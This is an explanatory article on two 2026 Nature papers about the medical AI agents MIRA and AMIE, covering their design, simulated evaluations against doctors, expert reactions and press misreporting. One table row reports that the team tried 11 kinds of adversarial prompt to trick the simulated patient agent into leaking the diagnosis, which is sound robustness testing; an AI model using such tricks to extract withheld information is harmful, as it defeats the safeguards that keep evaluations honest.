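# Reactions to the June 2026 Nature papers on the medical AI systems MIRA and AMIE

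## What the two papers tested and found

On 17 June 2026, the journal *Nature* published two papers on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that carry a patient's case from the first question to a treatment plan. MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), built by researchers in Dresden and Heidelberg, works through emergency department cases in a simulated hospital record system. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google research system, holds text conversations with patients, in this study over three visits. Each team compared its system with practising doctors on simulated cases, without real patients, and found that the system did about as well as the doctors or better.

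*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) reports the work on MIRA, and *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports the work on AMIE. Nature Asia's press summary presented both under the heading "autonomous medical AI agents", but the two systems do rather different things. MIRA orders tests, prescribes drugs and books operations through simulated hospital software. AMIE asks questions, explains, and writes a plan, but someone else would still have to place the orders.

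Both systems run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The general-purpose model in such a system is its base model, and scaffolding is everything developers add around it (instructions, software tools, retrieved documents, extra copies of the model with separate jobs). An agent is a language model that acts through software step by step, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. MIRA's base models are OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and AMIE's is Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. All three date from 2024.

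*Nature* published each paper with a peer review file, which contains the anonymous referees' reports and the authors' replies. In the file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the referees call MIRA by an earlier name, AIDOC.

### One emergency case, as MIRA works it

MIRA works in a sandbox, an isolated test version of a hospital's electronic health record that runs on a local server. An electronic health record is the software that stores patients' data and that doctors use to order tests and drugs. MIRA's requests follow FHIR, a standard format for exchanging data between real hospital systems, so in principle the same requests could go to a real one. According to TU Dresden (2026), MIRA was built this way because most existing medical AI sits outside the clinical workflow and handles one narrow task.

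A pneumonia case in Kather's (2026) supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* shows how a consultation works. MIRA starts with a single line, the patient's main complaint as staff noted it at triage, and then takes a history by chat. A second language model, the patient agent, plays the patient and answers from the written history of one real patient's illness. It is instructed to use lay language, answer open questions in one to three sentences, and reveal nothing that happened after the patient reached the hospital. MIRA's instructions are to begin with open questions, ask no more than two at a time, and finish the history before ordering anything.

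Once the patient's history is complete, MIRA calls a tool named Plan, which sends the whole conversation and any results so far to o1-preview, a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. o1-preview returns a list of next actions, with alternatives for situations such as an ultrasound being unavailable. GPT-4o, which conducts the conversation, is instructed to follow that list strictly.

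MIRA cannot physically examine patients, so when it requests an examination, the simulation returns the findings that the real doctor recorded at admission. The patient in this case had a cough, shortness of breath, a fever and weak breath sounds on both sides. MIRA ordered many blood tests. The white cell count was 13.6, above the normal limit of 10.0, which suggests infection. Albumin, C-reactive protein and D-dimer came back as "N/A" because the simulation can return only what the hospital measured at the time.

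MIRA also requested a CT scan of the chest and gave its reason. It received the radiologist's written report instead of the images, because it reads only text. The report described a dense consolidation, an area where fluid or inflamed tissue has replaced air, in the upper part of the left lung. After receiving test results, MIRA has to call Plan again before it treats the patient. It then prescribed two antibiotics with exact doses, listed the drugs that the patient already took at home, and ended the case by admitting the patient with a diagnosis of pneumonia.

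A surgical illness takes a longer route. In appendicitis MIRA typically starts medication after the scan, searches the hospital's catalogue for the right operation, requests it, and then adjusts the drugs around the surgery before it admits the patient. Across all these steps it has 11 tools:

| Tool | What MIRA can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| PatientHistory | Read documents from earlier care (pancreatic cancer cases only) |
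| PhysicalExaminationRequest | Retrieve the recorded examination findings |
| LabRequest | Order any of 246 laboratory tests |
| UrineRequest | Order any of 28 urine tests |
| MicrobiologyRequest | Order any of 176 cultures and other tests for infection |
| RadiologyRequest | Order a scan by type and body region |
| MedicationRequest | Prescribe a drug with dose, route and timing |
| ProcedureSearch | Search the catalogue of procedures |
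| ProcedureRequest | Schedule an operation or other procedure |
| Plan | Obtain a list of next steps from o1-preview |
| Admission | Admit the patient with a diagnosis and close the case |

Ferber and colleagues say these tools offer more than 85,000 options. Most are in the procedure catalogue, which has over 80,000 coded entries, and each search returns at most ten of them. Laboratory tests are not grouped into ready-made panels, so MIRA has to pick each value by name. The software blocks any choice outside the fixed lists, so MIRA cannot order a laboratory test that does not exist, though it can still order the wrong one.

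### How the Dresden and Heidelberg team tested it

The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research dataset of de-identified hospital records from about 300,000 patients treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. Ferber and colleagues looked for hospital stays in which one of eight diseases was both the emergency department diagnosis and the main diagnosis at discharge. This removed patients who came in with one problem and turned out days later to have another. The team kept only the earliest result of each test from the first 24 hours and blanked out any mention of the diagnosis in the reports.

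Two experienced physicians then went through a random 600 of these cases and dropped 26 in which the record lacked something essential, such as a chest image for a patient with pneumonia. That left 574:

- 148 cases of appendicitis
- 129 of cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder)
- 90 of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung)
- 54 of diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall)
- 52 of pancreatitis
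- 49 of urinary tract infection
- 29 of pneumonia
- 23 of pancreatic cancer

Two groups of doctors also worked through 311 of the 574 cases. The board-certified group had four fully trained specialists from a German university hospital. The mixed-seniority group had four trainees and two specialists, and was meant to resemble the usual staffing of a German emergency department. Each group divided the cases among its members, so each case has one verdict from each group and one from MIRA. The team chose the 311 so that MIRA had got the same proportion right as in the full set, which kept the sample from favouring either side by accident.

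The doctors questioned the same patient agent as MIRA and could request the same tests. Instead of calling tools, they used a screen that imitated hospital software, with a chat window, checkboxes for tests and a medication chart. Their conversations had no length limit, while MIRA had to finish in about 20 turns.

The team scored each diagnosis by having another language model compare it with the one in the discharge record. They used a language model because the same disease can go by many names, so "complicated appendicitis with local peritonitis and perforation" counts as appendicitis. A board-certified physician checked 200 of the model's decisions without knowing whether each diagnosis came from MIRA or a doctor, and agreed with 96.5% of them.

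MIRA named the right disease in 88.9% of the 574 cases, though its accuracy ranged from 98.6% in appendicitis to 72.4% in pneumonia. On the 311 shared cases the results were:

| Group | Correct diagnoses |
| --- | --- |
| MIRA | 87.8% |
| Board-certified group | 78.1% |
| Mixed-seniority group | 71.1% |

MIRA was right in about 30 more of the 311 cases than the board-certified group and about 50 more than the mixed-seniority group. Ferber and colleagues tested these gaps with McNemar's test, which suits paired data. It sets aside the cases that both sides got right or both got wrong and checks whether the rest favor one side more often than chance would allow. For both groups, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a gap was below one in a thousand.

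The team also compared MIRA's treatment decisions with the doctors', checking requested procedures against the original records and prescriptions against published guidelines. On most measures, MIRA's decisions matched the records and guidelines more often than the doctors' did. A physician reviewed the drug orders for 56 patients and found no dangerous interactions or allergy mismatches.

Every patient in the main set had actually been admitted to hospital, so those cases could not test whether MIRA would recognise someone fit to go home. The team therefore wrote 80 new cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism from MIMIC-IV templates, under a physician's supervision. Of these, 38 called for admission and 42 for discharge. A modified MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission. Its only errors were to admit 9 of the 42 who could have gone home.

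### AMIE's two agents

AMIE began as a system for diagnosis. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) had it interview actors in single conversations and found it more accurate than primary care physicians. The 2026 study by Liévin and colleagues covers what they call management reasoning, the decisions made during and after diagnosis: which tests to order, which treatment to start, when to wait, and what to change when the patient comes back no better. Management reasoning is harder to grade than diagnosis because two good doctors may treat the same patient differently and both be right.

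Patients expect a chat system to reply within seconds, and even a language model takes longer than that to read the hundred pages of guidelines it may need to do this. Google therefore divided the work between two agents. The paper cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking for this design.

The dialogue agent is the faster one, taking a few seconds per message. In that time it plans what to do next, drafts a reply, and revises the draft against a list of quality criteria. It also keeps running notes that carry over from one visit to the next, with a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses, and the current management plan. Google trained this agent largely on simulated consultations, together with some real medical dialogues and question-answering tasks, then refined it with human and AI feedback on its answers.

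The slower management agent writes the plan. It has a library of 627 clinical guidelines, which set out recommended care for a given condition. The library contains 10.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), several times more than the model can take in at once. The agent therefore starts by writing up to five search queries, which the system matches against the guidelines' titles and short abstracts. The agent then gets the full text of the guidelines selected by this search, about six on average.

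The system uses the guidelines to draft four plans. In each, it analyses the patient, sets goals, then lists the steps and cites a guideline for them. It then merges the four drafts into a single plan, again using the guidelines. Writing several drafts lets it try different strategies before settling on one. The designers used automatic scoring to choose among possible set-ups, and aimed for the system to produce a plan within a minute.

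A minute is still a long time in a live chat, and one referee asked in the peer review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026) whether the plan could lag behind the conversation. The authors replied that it can, by a few turns. But the dialogue agent always has the full transcript, so it can react to new information while it waits, and in most turns the plan does not change. When the conversation ends, the management agent makes a final plan from everything the patient has said, and AMIE uses that plan in its written assessment.

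### An examination with actors

Google compared AMIE with doctors using an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a format medical schools use to test practical skill. The candidate sees an actor who plays a patient from a script, and examiners grade the encounter against fixed criteria. The same referee thought the paper was significant mainly because it used an OSCE, which licensing examinations around the world also rely on.

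Clinicians in Canada and India wrote 100 scenarios, 20 in each of five areas of medicine, including cardiology and neurology. Every scenario has one correct diagnosis and a reference plan for each visit. The plans follow guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and from BMJ Best Practice, a reference service for clinicians. Some scenarios were deliberately difficult, and in these the patient might hold back part of the truth or have several diseases whose treatments conflict.

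A trained patient actor went through each scenario twice, once with AMIE and once with one of 21 primary care physicians, in random order. Each run had three visits by text chat, with new symptoms and test results at the second and third. The visits were usually about two days apart, even when they were weeks apart in the script. Neither the actors nor the graders knew whether a consultation came from AMIE or a doctor. The physicians could consult the same 627 guidelines as AMIE, take notes, and reread the earlier conversations.

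After every visit, AMIE and the physician each filled in a questionnaire listing possible diagnoses, relevant guidelines, and a plan for tests, treatment and follow-up. Thirty specialists graded the answers. Three of them graded each case independently, and the median of their scores was used. They judged the plans on 15 criteria, including whether a plan was appropriate overall, precise enough, and consistent with the guidelines. Specialists and actors also rated broader qualities, such as how well the patient was involved in decisions. A preprint of the study, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025), *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, used ten specialists, and its percentages differ from those in *Nature*.

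Liévin and colleagues sum up the outcome as "non-inferior". In clinical trials, this means that the new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. Liévin and colleagues give no margin in their statistical section. They describe McNemar tests for a difference on each criterion at each visit, corrected for the large number of tests. They found that the physicians did not score significantly higher than AMIE on any of the 15 criteria at any visit. Google wrote in its announcement that AMIE "matched clinicians in overall management reasoning".

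The specialists found AMIE's overall plan appropriate more often at all three visits (95% against 72% at the first), and rated it higher for following treatment guidelines and for precision. A precise plan specifies, for example, the antibiotic, dose, route and number of days, rather than just recommending an antibiotic.

### A written test on drugs

The second, smaller part of the AMIE paper is RxQA, a multiple-choice test of drug knowledge. Half of its 600 questions are based on US drug labels and half on the British National Formulary, the standard British reference on medicines. Gemini 1.5 Flash drafted the questions, and the team kept those that the model could answer correctly only when given the drug information. Pharmacists in each country then corrected the wording and answers and rated the difficulty.

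AMIE and a panel of primary care physicians, three for each country's questions, took the test both with and without the reference material. AMIE scored higher on the harder questions in both conditions, with 50.6% against the physicians' 41.5% without the material and 57.9% against 47.8% with it. The difference on the easier questions was not significant. Access to the material raised scores for both AMIE and the physicians, by about 20 percentage points on the easier questions and by six or seven on the harder ones. The highest score in any condition was only 73.8%, which AMIE achieved on the easier questions with the material.

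## Who responded, and how accurately the press reported the results

Outside experts had read both papers and written comments on them before *Nature* released them at 16:00 UK time on 17 June. Much of the public comment comes from one page, the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*. The centre is a press office in London that collects scientists' views on new research and passes them to reporters. It published seven statements on MIRA and AMIE, five from researchers at British universities and two from its Spanish counterpart.

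### Seven experts and their interests

| Expert | Field and post | Declared interests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignacio Miranda Gómez | Breast imaging, head of unit at two Barcelona medical centres | Did not answer the request |
| Alfonso Valencia | Life sciences director, Barcelona Supercomputing Centre | Did not answer the request |
| Dominic Oliver | Psychiatry, University of Oxford | Consultancy fees from Google DeepMind, which is also a partner in a study Oliver leads |
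| Julie Jacko | Health informatics and data science, University of Edinburgh | None |
| Catherine Pope | Medical sociology, University of Oxford | Research projects with companies that sell AI note-taking and patient-navigation tools; book royalties; several unpaid or advisory roles |
| Midhun Parakkal Unni | AI for health, University of Sheffield | Past jobs at three technology companies, none of them involved in either study |
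| Wei Xing | Mathematical and physical sciences, University of Sheffield | None |

Two experts did not respond when asked about conflicts of interest, according to notes under their statements in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). The London page prints declarations from the five experts in Britain but has nothing on these two, so their missing answers are easy to overlook. The Spanish centre republished the statements by Pope, Unni and Xing but not those by Oliver and Jacko.

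Oliver is the only one of the seven to declare a tie to a company behind either system. The fees were for other work, and the joint study, which the Wellcome Trust funds, concerns conversational AI in psychiatry. Oliver lists three limitations (no real patients, few conditions, text only) and concludes that neither tool is ready for the clinic. But Oliver also calls the studies a "promising and safe first step" and suggests that AMIE and MIRA may do better today with newer models, because the work is about two years old.

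Judging by their posts, none of the seven commenters works in emergency medicine or general practice, the two settings that the studies imitated. Most of their comments are about study design, where experience in those settings matters less. They also wrote quickly, which sometimes led to mistakes. For example, Unni names the use of a patient simulated by a language model as a main limitation of "the papers", though AMIE's patients were human actors.

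### Readers with more time or more access

The cardiologist Eric Topol commented independently of both centres in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, an essay published on the same day as the papers. It appeared in a newsletter whose proceeds go to Scripps Research, an American research institute, and Topol declares no conflict of interest. He read the supplementary material as well as the papers, and described the two systems as a major advance "within the constraints of a simulation, not real medicine". He was impressed by MIRA's handling of appendicitis and AMIE's memory across visits, but was much less sure that following guidelines so closely is a good thing.

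Anonymous referees reviewed both papers before publication. MIRA's peer review file lists five referees, but two only helped another with a report, so the file contains three separate opinions, one of them from a surgeon who also builds AI products. AMIE's file has reports from three referees, at least one of them a physician. *Nature* does not name the referees, so people outside the journal cannot check their interests the way they can check Oliver's.

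Valencia told the Science Media Centre that independent evaluation of AMIE is impossible because it is not open-source. The physician among AMIE's referees had made the same complaint in the first round of review, and Palepu and colleagues then let this referee use the model and read the scenarios and some of the doctors' conversations. The referee found AMIE slow and clunky, and thought that it asked many questions without homing in on a diagnosis, rather like a medical student. This is one person's impression, and the software's slowness may have influenced it, but it comes from the only outside test of AMIE in the debate. Outside experts who were not referees, including those quoted in the press, still cannot evaluate AMIE independently.

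### What the *Financial Times* reported

The Financial Times article *AI medical tools match or surpass doctors for advice* quotes three of the seven experts, Pope, Jacko and Xing. All of these quotations also appear in the London roundup, so the reporter probably took them from there. The article's quotation from Jakob Kather, who led the work on MIRA, matches the announcement by his research centre in Dresden, the EKFZ for Digital Health. Reporters can properly use such statements, which press offices issue for that purpose, but several news stories that look like separate assessments draw on the same few texts.

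The article's third paragraph clearly reports a warning from the inventors and independent experts that both tests took place in controlled simulations and did not show that the tools were ready for clinical use. The article later adds that MIRA suggested care that departed from best practice for a small share of patients, and that its simulated patients may have described their illness in a more orderly way than people in a real emergency department do.

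The article mentions "latent reasoning errors" in AMIE without explaining them, but an exchange in the peer review file shows what they are. The physician referee noticed that AMIE's management agent had proposed teaching a patient with depression the emergency signs of heart attack and stroke. Palepu and colleagues replied that the mistake occurred in the agent's intermediate reasoning and did not carry over into the final plan. The referee still found it concerning and asked how often such mistakes happen and how often they lead to a wrong answer.

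None of the three outside quotations in the Financial Times article is about replacing doctors. Pope called this unlikely in her full statement, but the newspaper left that part out. The article comes closest to the subject with Kather's comparison of AI agents to an aircraft's autopilot, in which the agents take over routine work while physicians keep the final responsibility.

The Financial Times's choice of quotations also directs more of the criticism at AMIE than at MIRA. Jacko and Xing had each written separate comments on the two papers, but the article omits their objections to MIRA, including the small number of doctors and the extra blood tests. Jacko had written that many of AMIE's gains lay in the precision and completeness of its plans, with no clear difference in clinical correctness. The Financial Times applied this remark to "the AI models' superiority" in general, which is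 wrong for MIRA because its main result is a difference in correctness, measured by the share of diagnoses it got right.

The weakest claim in the Financial Times article, made just before its warning about readiness, is that the studies suggest specialist health tools can give better medical advice than general consumer models. The article cites no result in support. Both studies mainly compared their systems with doctors, and MIRA itself consists of general models given tools and instructions. Near the end of the article, Xing notes that general-purpose models scored about as well as AMIE on one benchmark in the AMIE paper. Xing took this as a sign that AMIE's edge may come from general progress in AI models. One benchmark cannot settle how the systems compare over a whole consultation, but it is the article's only evidence on this point, and it counts against the earlier claim.

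### Three scores for MIRA and one misplaced panel

Three figures for MIRA's diagnostic accuracy are in circulation. All of them are genuine, but they belong to different comparisons:

| MIRA's score | Cases | Doctors' score on the same cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 88.9% | All 574 | None, as the doctors did not see all of them |
| 87.8% | 311 | 78.1% (four board-certified physicians) |
| 87.1% | 311 | 71.1% (four trainees and two specialists) |

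The last two rows follow from counts in the supplement by Ferber and colleagues. The board-certified doctors scored 78.1%, or 243 of 311 cases. MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and these doctors alone in 18, so MIRA got 30 more right, for a total of 273 (87.8%). The mixed-seniority doctors scored 71.1%, or 221 cases. MIRA alone was right in 64 cases and these doctors alone in 14, so MIRA got 50 more right, for a total of 271 (87.1%).

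MIRA has two fewer correct answers in one comparison than in the other, although the cases are the same. A likely reason is that the team compared MIRA with the mixed group first, then recruited the board-certified physicians during peer review and repeated the evaluation. A second run or a second round of scoring could easily differ by two cases.

Press reports attributed the doctors' score to the wrong panel. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, compares MIRA's 87.8% with 78.1% from "a panel of six physicians across specialities". The Financial Times described the panel in nearly the same words but gave MIRA 87.1%. The 78.1% was the score of the four board-certified physicians. MIRA beat the six doctors by 50 cases, so if they had scored 78.1%, MIRA would have scored 94%, a figure that nobody has reported. Ferber and colleagues also told a referee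 that the board-certified physicians had been more accurate than the earlier group of six.

The Financial Times thus combined MIRA's score from one comparison with the doctors' score from the other. This shrinks the gap only slightly, from 9.7 percentage points to 9.0. The headcount matters more, because it makes the human score seem to come from more people than it did. Four people produced it, averaging about 78 cases each.

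The "six" may be left over from an earlier draft. Ferber and colleagues first submitted the paper with only the mixed group, and a referee objected to the phrase "significantly outperforming six human physicians" in the abstract. Jacko told the Science Media Centre that the press release on MIRA described the findings accurately, but if that was the *Nature* release, it contained this mistake. Topol correctly assigned the 78.1% to the four board-certified physicians, but he described the other group as two specialists and two residents, when it had four residents.

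Some accounts also misstate the number of cases in the comparison. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* reports about 87% for MIRA against 78% for six doctors "across more than 500 emergency-department cases", but the doctors worked through only 311. Topol likewise writes as if the comparison covered 500, and the press release can be read the same way because it gives the larger number shortly before the scores.

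### Diseases, countries and kinds of test

In its second paragraph, the Financial Times names two diseases in which MIRA outperformed physicians, pancreatic cancer and pneumonia. Neither is a strong example. Over 21 pancreatic cancer patients, MIRA tied with the board-certified group, each getting three cases right that the other got wrong, and led the mixed group by one case. In pneumonia, MIRA got five more of the 26 cases right than the board-certified group, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance more than one time in five, even before correcting for testing eight diseases at once.

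The Financial Times wrote of "analyses" of these diseases, which might include treatment, but the treatment results give little support to the cancer example. MIRA requested 21 of the 73 procedures in the pancreatic cancer records and the board-certified group requested 11, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no difference. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* names the same two diseases and explicitly says that MIRA was better at diagnosing them. The comparison with the board-certified group contradicts this for pancreatic cancer.

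The Next Web wrongly reported that AMIE competed with "21 UK GPs". The 21 physicians worked in India and Canada. One referee told Palepu and colleagues that the guidelines seemed to come entirely from the UK, and asked whether that was fair to these physicians. The error obscures this objection, because British GPs would have used the same guidance every day. The confusion may have come from the press release, which mentions the physicians and the British guidelines in the same sentence.

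The same article repeats several of the experts' criticisms without naming the experts, and it changes two of them. Xing had said that MIRA ordered roughly twice as many blood tests as the doctors, but The Next Web wrote only "tests". That is misleading because MIRA was more sparing with scans. Ferber and colleagues measured how many of the scans each side ordered were absent from the original record. MIRA did better on this measure for 130 of the 311 patients, the board-certified group did better for 22, and the two tied for the rest.

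The other change obscures a source's financial interests. The Next Web credits "the researchers" with the point that the tested models are about two years old and so probably weaker than current ones. In the London roundup, Oliver makes this point. It is reasonable, and Topol also called the models obsolete. But readers of The Next Web can't tell from the article that the remark matches one by Oliver, who has taken fees from Google DeepMind.

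Some inaccuracies came from the choice of a single word or phrase. The press release says that AMIE's treatments and investigations were better in "preciseness", meaning their level of detail. The Decoder reported this as more accurate plans, and the summary by Science Media Centre Spain as "treatment accuracy". The specialists did also judge AMIE's plans appropriate more often, so the new wording has some basis, but it reports a different measurement, because a precise plan can still be wrong. The press release was itself unclear about the drug test. It says AMIE did better in "difficult cases", which sounds like patients but refers to the harder questions in a multiple-choice exam. The Financial Times repeated the phrase.

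### Headlines and caveats

Outlets differed most in how soon they told readers that the results came from simulations. The Financial Times did not mention this until its third paragraph. The trade site pharmaphorum had the boldest headline of the group, *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making*, but its first sentence specified "virtual testing" and added that the developers think it too early for real-world use. The Next Web mentioned the absence of real patients in its headline. Science Media Centre Spain included the word "simulations" in its headline and explained in its summary that simulated and retrospective data limit the conclusions. The German site The Decoder also included a caution in its headline, but it concerned how well such systems will age.

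"Beat" is defensible for MIRA's diagnoses, where the overall lead was too large to attribute to chance, but it is stronger than the team's final wording. Ferber and colleagues told a referee that they had rephrased their conclusions to say that the system performs comparably to physicians on the tasks tested, and had moved away from presenting AI as superior to humans. The Next Web's headline described both systems as matching or beating doctors "on diagnosis", which was not the main subject of the AMIE study.

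News outlets repeated the caveats about as reliably as the errors. The *Financial Times*' Chinese site ran the English article in full, including its warning about clinical use and its error about the six physicians.

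## What simulated patients can show

The Next Web's headline, "none of the patients were real", stated the most common objection to both studies. The headline is accurate about the conversations, since nobody who was ill typed to MIRA or AMIE, but less accurate about the illnesses in MIRA's test. The blood results and scan reports that MIRA received came from real patients in Boston, and a language model supplied only the patients' side of the conversation. Valencia (2026) therefore accurately described the test as an evaluation on hundreds of real emergency department cases. In AMIE's study, people typed the patients' answers, but the diseases were scripted. Xing, in comments to Science Media Centre Spain (2026), counted the use of real records as a strength of the MIRA study compared with AMIE's.

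### What real records and actors each preserve

A real record contains complications that a scenario writer might leave out. According to the supplement by Ferber and colleagues, 156 of MIRA's patients took no regular medication, while one took 34 drugs at once. Many had other illnesses besides the one the team was scoring. One patient had diabetes and a dangerously high potassium level of 7.0, and MIRA treated the potassium as well as the main problem. A referee had complained that every case fitted one of eight single-diagnosis templates. The team replied that it used the eight labels only to pick and score cases, and that each patient kept their other medical problems.

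But a record holds only what somebody wrote down. The patient agent is instructed to treat any symptom missing from the history as absent and to tell the doctor so. If MIRA or a doctor asks a good question that nobody at the Boston hospital asked, the agent answers with a definite "no", which may be false. The agent also treats the hospital's list of home medication as correct, even where the list is marked as possibly inaccurate, and can recite all of it on request. Real patients are less dependable. Ferber and colleagues cite a study of hospital admissions in which more than half of the patients had at least one unintended error in their medication records, and compiling a good list took a median of 24 minutes.

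Tests have the same limit, because the simulation returns "N/A" for anything the hospital did not measure. One referee suggested a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a clinician secretly plays the hospital's computer system and adds delays, shortages and believable results for the missing tests. Ferber and colleagues answered that this would be a separate study. They also didn't want a language model to invent results, since an invented value would have to fit all of the patient's other diseases and drugs. That is a sensible reason, but "N/A" is also a hint that the original doctors did not think the test worth ordering.

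Another of MIRA's referees recommended using actors, as Google had, because they can improvise, misread a question, or answer one that the scriptwriter never thought of. Ferber and colleagues replied that actors would have limited the number of cases and would not guarantee realistic patients either. In Google's earlier diagnostic study, the actors were medical students, trainee doctors and nurse practitioners, who may well describe symptoms more clearly than the public does. An OSCE is also meant to make encounters more uniform than they are in a clinic. Both points are fair, but they show only that actors have weaknesses too.

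Treatment could not change what happened to the patient in either study. MIRA always receives the earliest result on file for each test, so its choice of antibiotic can't bring down a fever or do harm. AMIE's patients come back twice, but the scenarios set out in advance what the actor should report at each visit, so a poor plan at the first visit does not produce a sicker patient at the second. Both studies measured whether decisions agreed with records, guidelines or specialists' opinions, but could not measure whether patients would have recovered.

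### The "perfect historian"

The most serious objection to MIRA's simulated patients came from the referee who had recommended actors. In the first round of review, this referee wrote that a patient agent turns history-taking into information extraction, whereas doctors have to explore under uncertainty. In the second round, the referee added that discharge summaries are coherent accounts that doctors write afterwards, so an agent built on them "effectively acts as a perfect historian".

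Suppose a patient spends ten minutes talking about a bad back, a daughter's wedding and some stomach pain. The doctor knows the diagnosis by the time they write the summary, so they include the location and timing of the stomach pain and leave out the wedding. A language model that plays the patient using this summary can pass on its order and emphasis without naming the disease. MIRA would then start with part of the diagnostic work already done by the doctor.

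Ferber and colleagues replied that the patient agent never sees the full discharge summary. It sees only the history of the present illness, the section that describes the symptoms and how they developed. This keeps out most of what happened later in the hospital, but a doctor wrote that section as well. The team also ran a series of tests on the patient agent:

| Test | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
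| Leaks | A physician and a language model checked all 933 conversations (311 cases, each with MIRA and both groups of doctors) for diagnostic conclusions that a patient could not yet know | None found |
| Adversarial prompts | The team tried 11 kinds of trick for extracting the diagnosis on 80 cases, 880 prompts in all | No leaks |
| Rephrased questions | The team asked 622 questions from the study again in different words | Same content in 99.4% of pairs |
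| Agreement with the history | A physician compared the original answers with the written history | 99.3% of the answers that could be checked agreed |
| Altered patients | The team changed the patient's attitude, language or sex in six ways, on 80 cases each | MIRA's diagnostic accuracy stayed stable |

The first two tests deal well with the worry that the patient agent simply gives the answer away. In 31 of the 933 conversations, the patient mentioned results from before the visit, most often in diseases such as pancreatic cancer, where people frequently arrive with earlier scans. The team counted these cases separately because a real patient would also know about earlier results.

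But the referee was worried about coherence, and a simulated patient can be too coherent without leaking the diagnosis. A patient who never says "appendicitis" can still describe, in textbook order, a pain that began around the navel and moved to the lower right. The patient agent also gives the same answer however the doctor words the question, which is useful for a benchmark but lends the objection some support, because people in pain are rarely so consistent.

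The altered patients were a more relevant test. One kept mentioning a friend who had similar symptoms and turned out to have cancer. Another insisted on being perfectly healthy, and a third was terrified of a fatal diagnosis. One spoke only French and another only German. For the last, the team specified the patient's sex and told the agent to ignore anything in the history that contradicted it. MIRA coped with all of them. However, each instruction only added an attitude, a language or a sex to the same orderly history. None made the patient forget things, wander off the subject or contradict an earlier answer. Fluent written French is also a much smaller obstacle for GPT-4o than a language barrier is in a busy emergency department. Ferber and colleagues list omissions, hesitant speech and inconsistent answers as things others could test with their published code.

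They also tried to examine coherence directly by splitting the patient's side of 80 MIRA conversations into 1,344 short statements. A physician and a language model each marked those that helped with the diagnosis. The useful share ranged from about 22% in pneumonia to 43% in pancreatitis. Useful statements generally came throughout the conversation, although in appendicitis they had all appeared by the halfway point. The team concluded that the patient agent does not reveal the diagnosis all at once at the start.

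This is weak evidence about coherence, and Ferber and colleagues call it exploratory. The marking instructions class "okay" and "thank you" as unhelpful, and MIRA has to explain each step to the patient, which invites such replies. A clear, polite patient would therefore get a low score. The team had no recordings of real emergency patients for comparison and found no accepted measure of how coherent such patients are. The studies it did find suggest that doctors shape much of the patient's story. In one, patients spoke for about 12 seconds on average before somebody interrupted, and only about a fifth finished their opening statement.

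The team's best argument is that the comparison was fair because MIRA and the doctors questioned the same patient agent. If the agent's clear answers made the cases easier, they did so for both. MIRA might then score lower than 87.8% with real patients, but its lead over the doctors would stand.

That follows only if clear answers help doctors and MIRA equally, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Helen Salisbury, writing about chatbots in general in BMJ Future Health (2026), noted that they are much better at diagnosing AI-simulated patients than real people. Salisbury argued that real patients leave out relevant symptoms and add distracting details, and that deciding what to set aside takes a kind of clinical reasoning that language models lack. If this applies to MIRA, the simulation removed a task that doctors do better, and MIRA's lead would shrink with real patients. The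 study can't show whether it does, because all its patients gave clear answers.

The doctors who used the simulation did not rate it either. A referee asked the team to survey them on how realistic the patient's dialogue and the flow of information seemed. Ferber and colleagues declined because the doctors had already finished and might not remember accurately, and they listed the missing survey as a limitation. They suggested that the doctors' success in completing the tasks implicitly validated the simulation, but people can complete a task without finding it realistic.

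The referee who raised the "perfect historian" problem accepted the new tests in the third round. The referee wrote that the tests suggested the agent was robust, but that only a prospective trial, which follows real patients from the moment they arrive, could fully remove the limitation, and added that the team had done "everything possible in silico", meaning by computer. That is a little generous, since the team could also have built a forgetful or rambling patient agent. But this would not have settled the matter either, because the team would have had to decide how forgetful and how rambling to make it, and nobody has measured that in real patients well enough to guide the choice. The team acknowledged the problem, as the Financial Times reported.

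### How the team chose MIRA's cases

Two referees also objected that the team had removed cases with an ambiguous diagnosis, which are common in real emergency medicine. Ferber and colleagues replied that their physicians had dropped the 26 cases because data were missing, and none because it was hard. Fifteen of the 26 were cholecystitis, six pneumonia, three urinary tract infection, one appendicitis and one pancreatitis. In a typical case, a pneumonia patient had arrived from another hospital with a chest X-ray that never entered the Boston records. The defence is convincing for these 26 cases, because neither MIRA nor the doctors could have seen the missing evidence.

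An earlier step in the selection removed more uncertainty. The team kept only cases with the same diagnosis in the emergency department and at discharge. This excluded patients whose first doctors were wrong, leaving only cases that the original doctors had solved early. Two physicians who knew each diagnosis then reviewed whether a clinician could have reached it with the first day's information. A patient in the final set might still arrive with a vague complaint, and neither MIRA nor the doctors got a list of possible answers.

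In a later check, a physician with emergency experience reviewed all the first-day data for 90 of the cases and agreed with the recorded diagnosis every time. Ferber and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the recorded diagnoses are sound. The agreement also suggests that little doubt remained once all the data were available, and that the difficulty lay mostly in asking for the right information.

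The range of illnesses is also narrow. None of the patients had a heart attack, a stroke or a panic attack. They all came from one large academic hospital, and the surgeon among the referees noted that the hospital performed an unusual number of major operations for pancreatic cancer. Ferber and colleagues replied that pancreatic cancer made up only 4% of the cases and that the other seven diseases are common in emergency departments.

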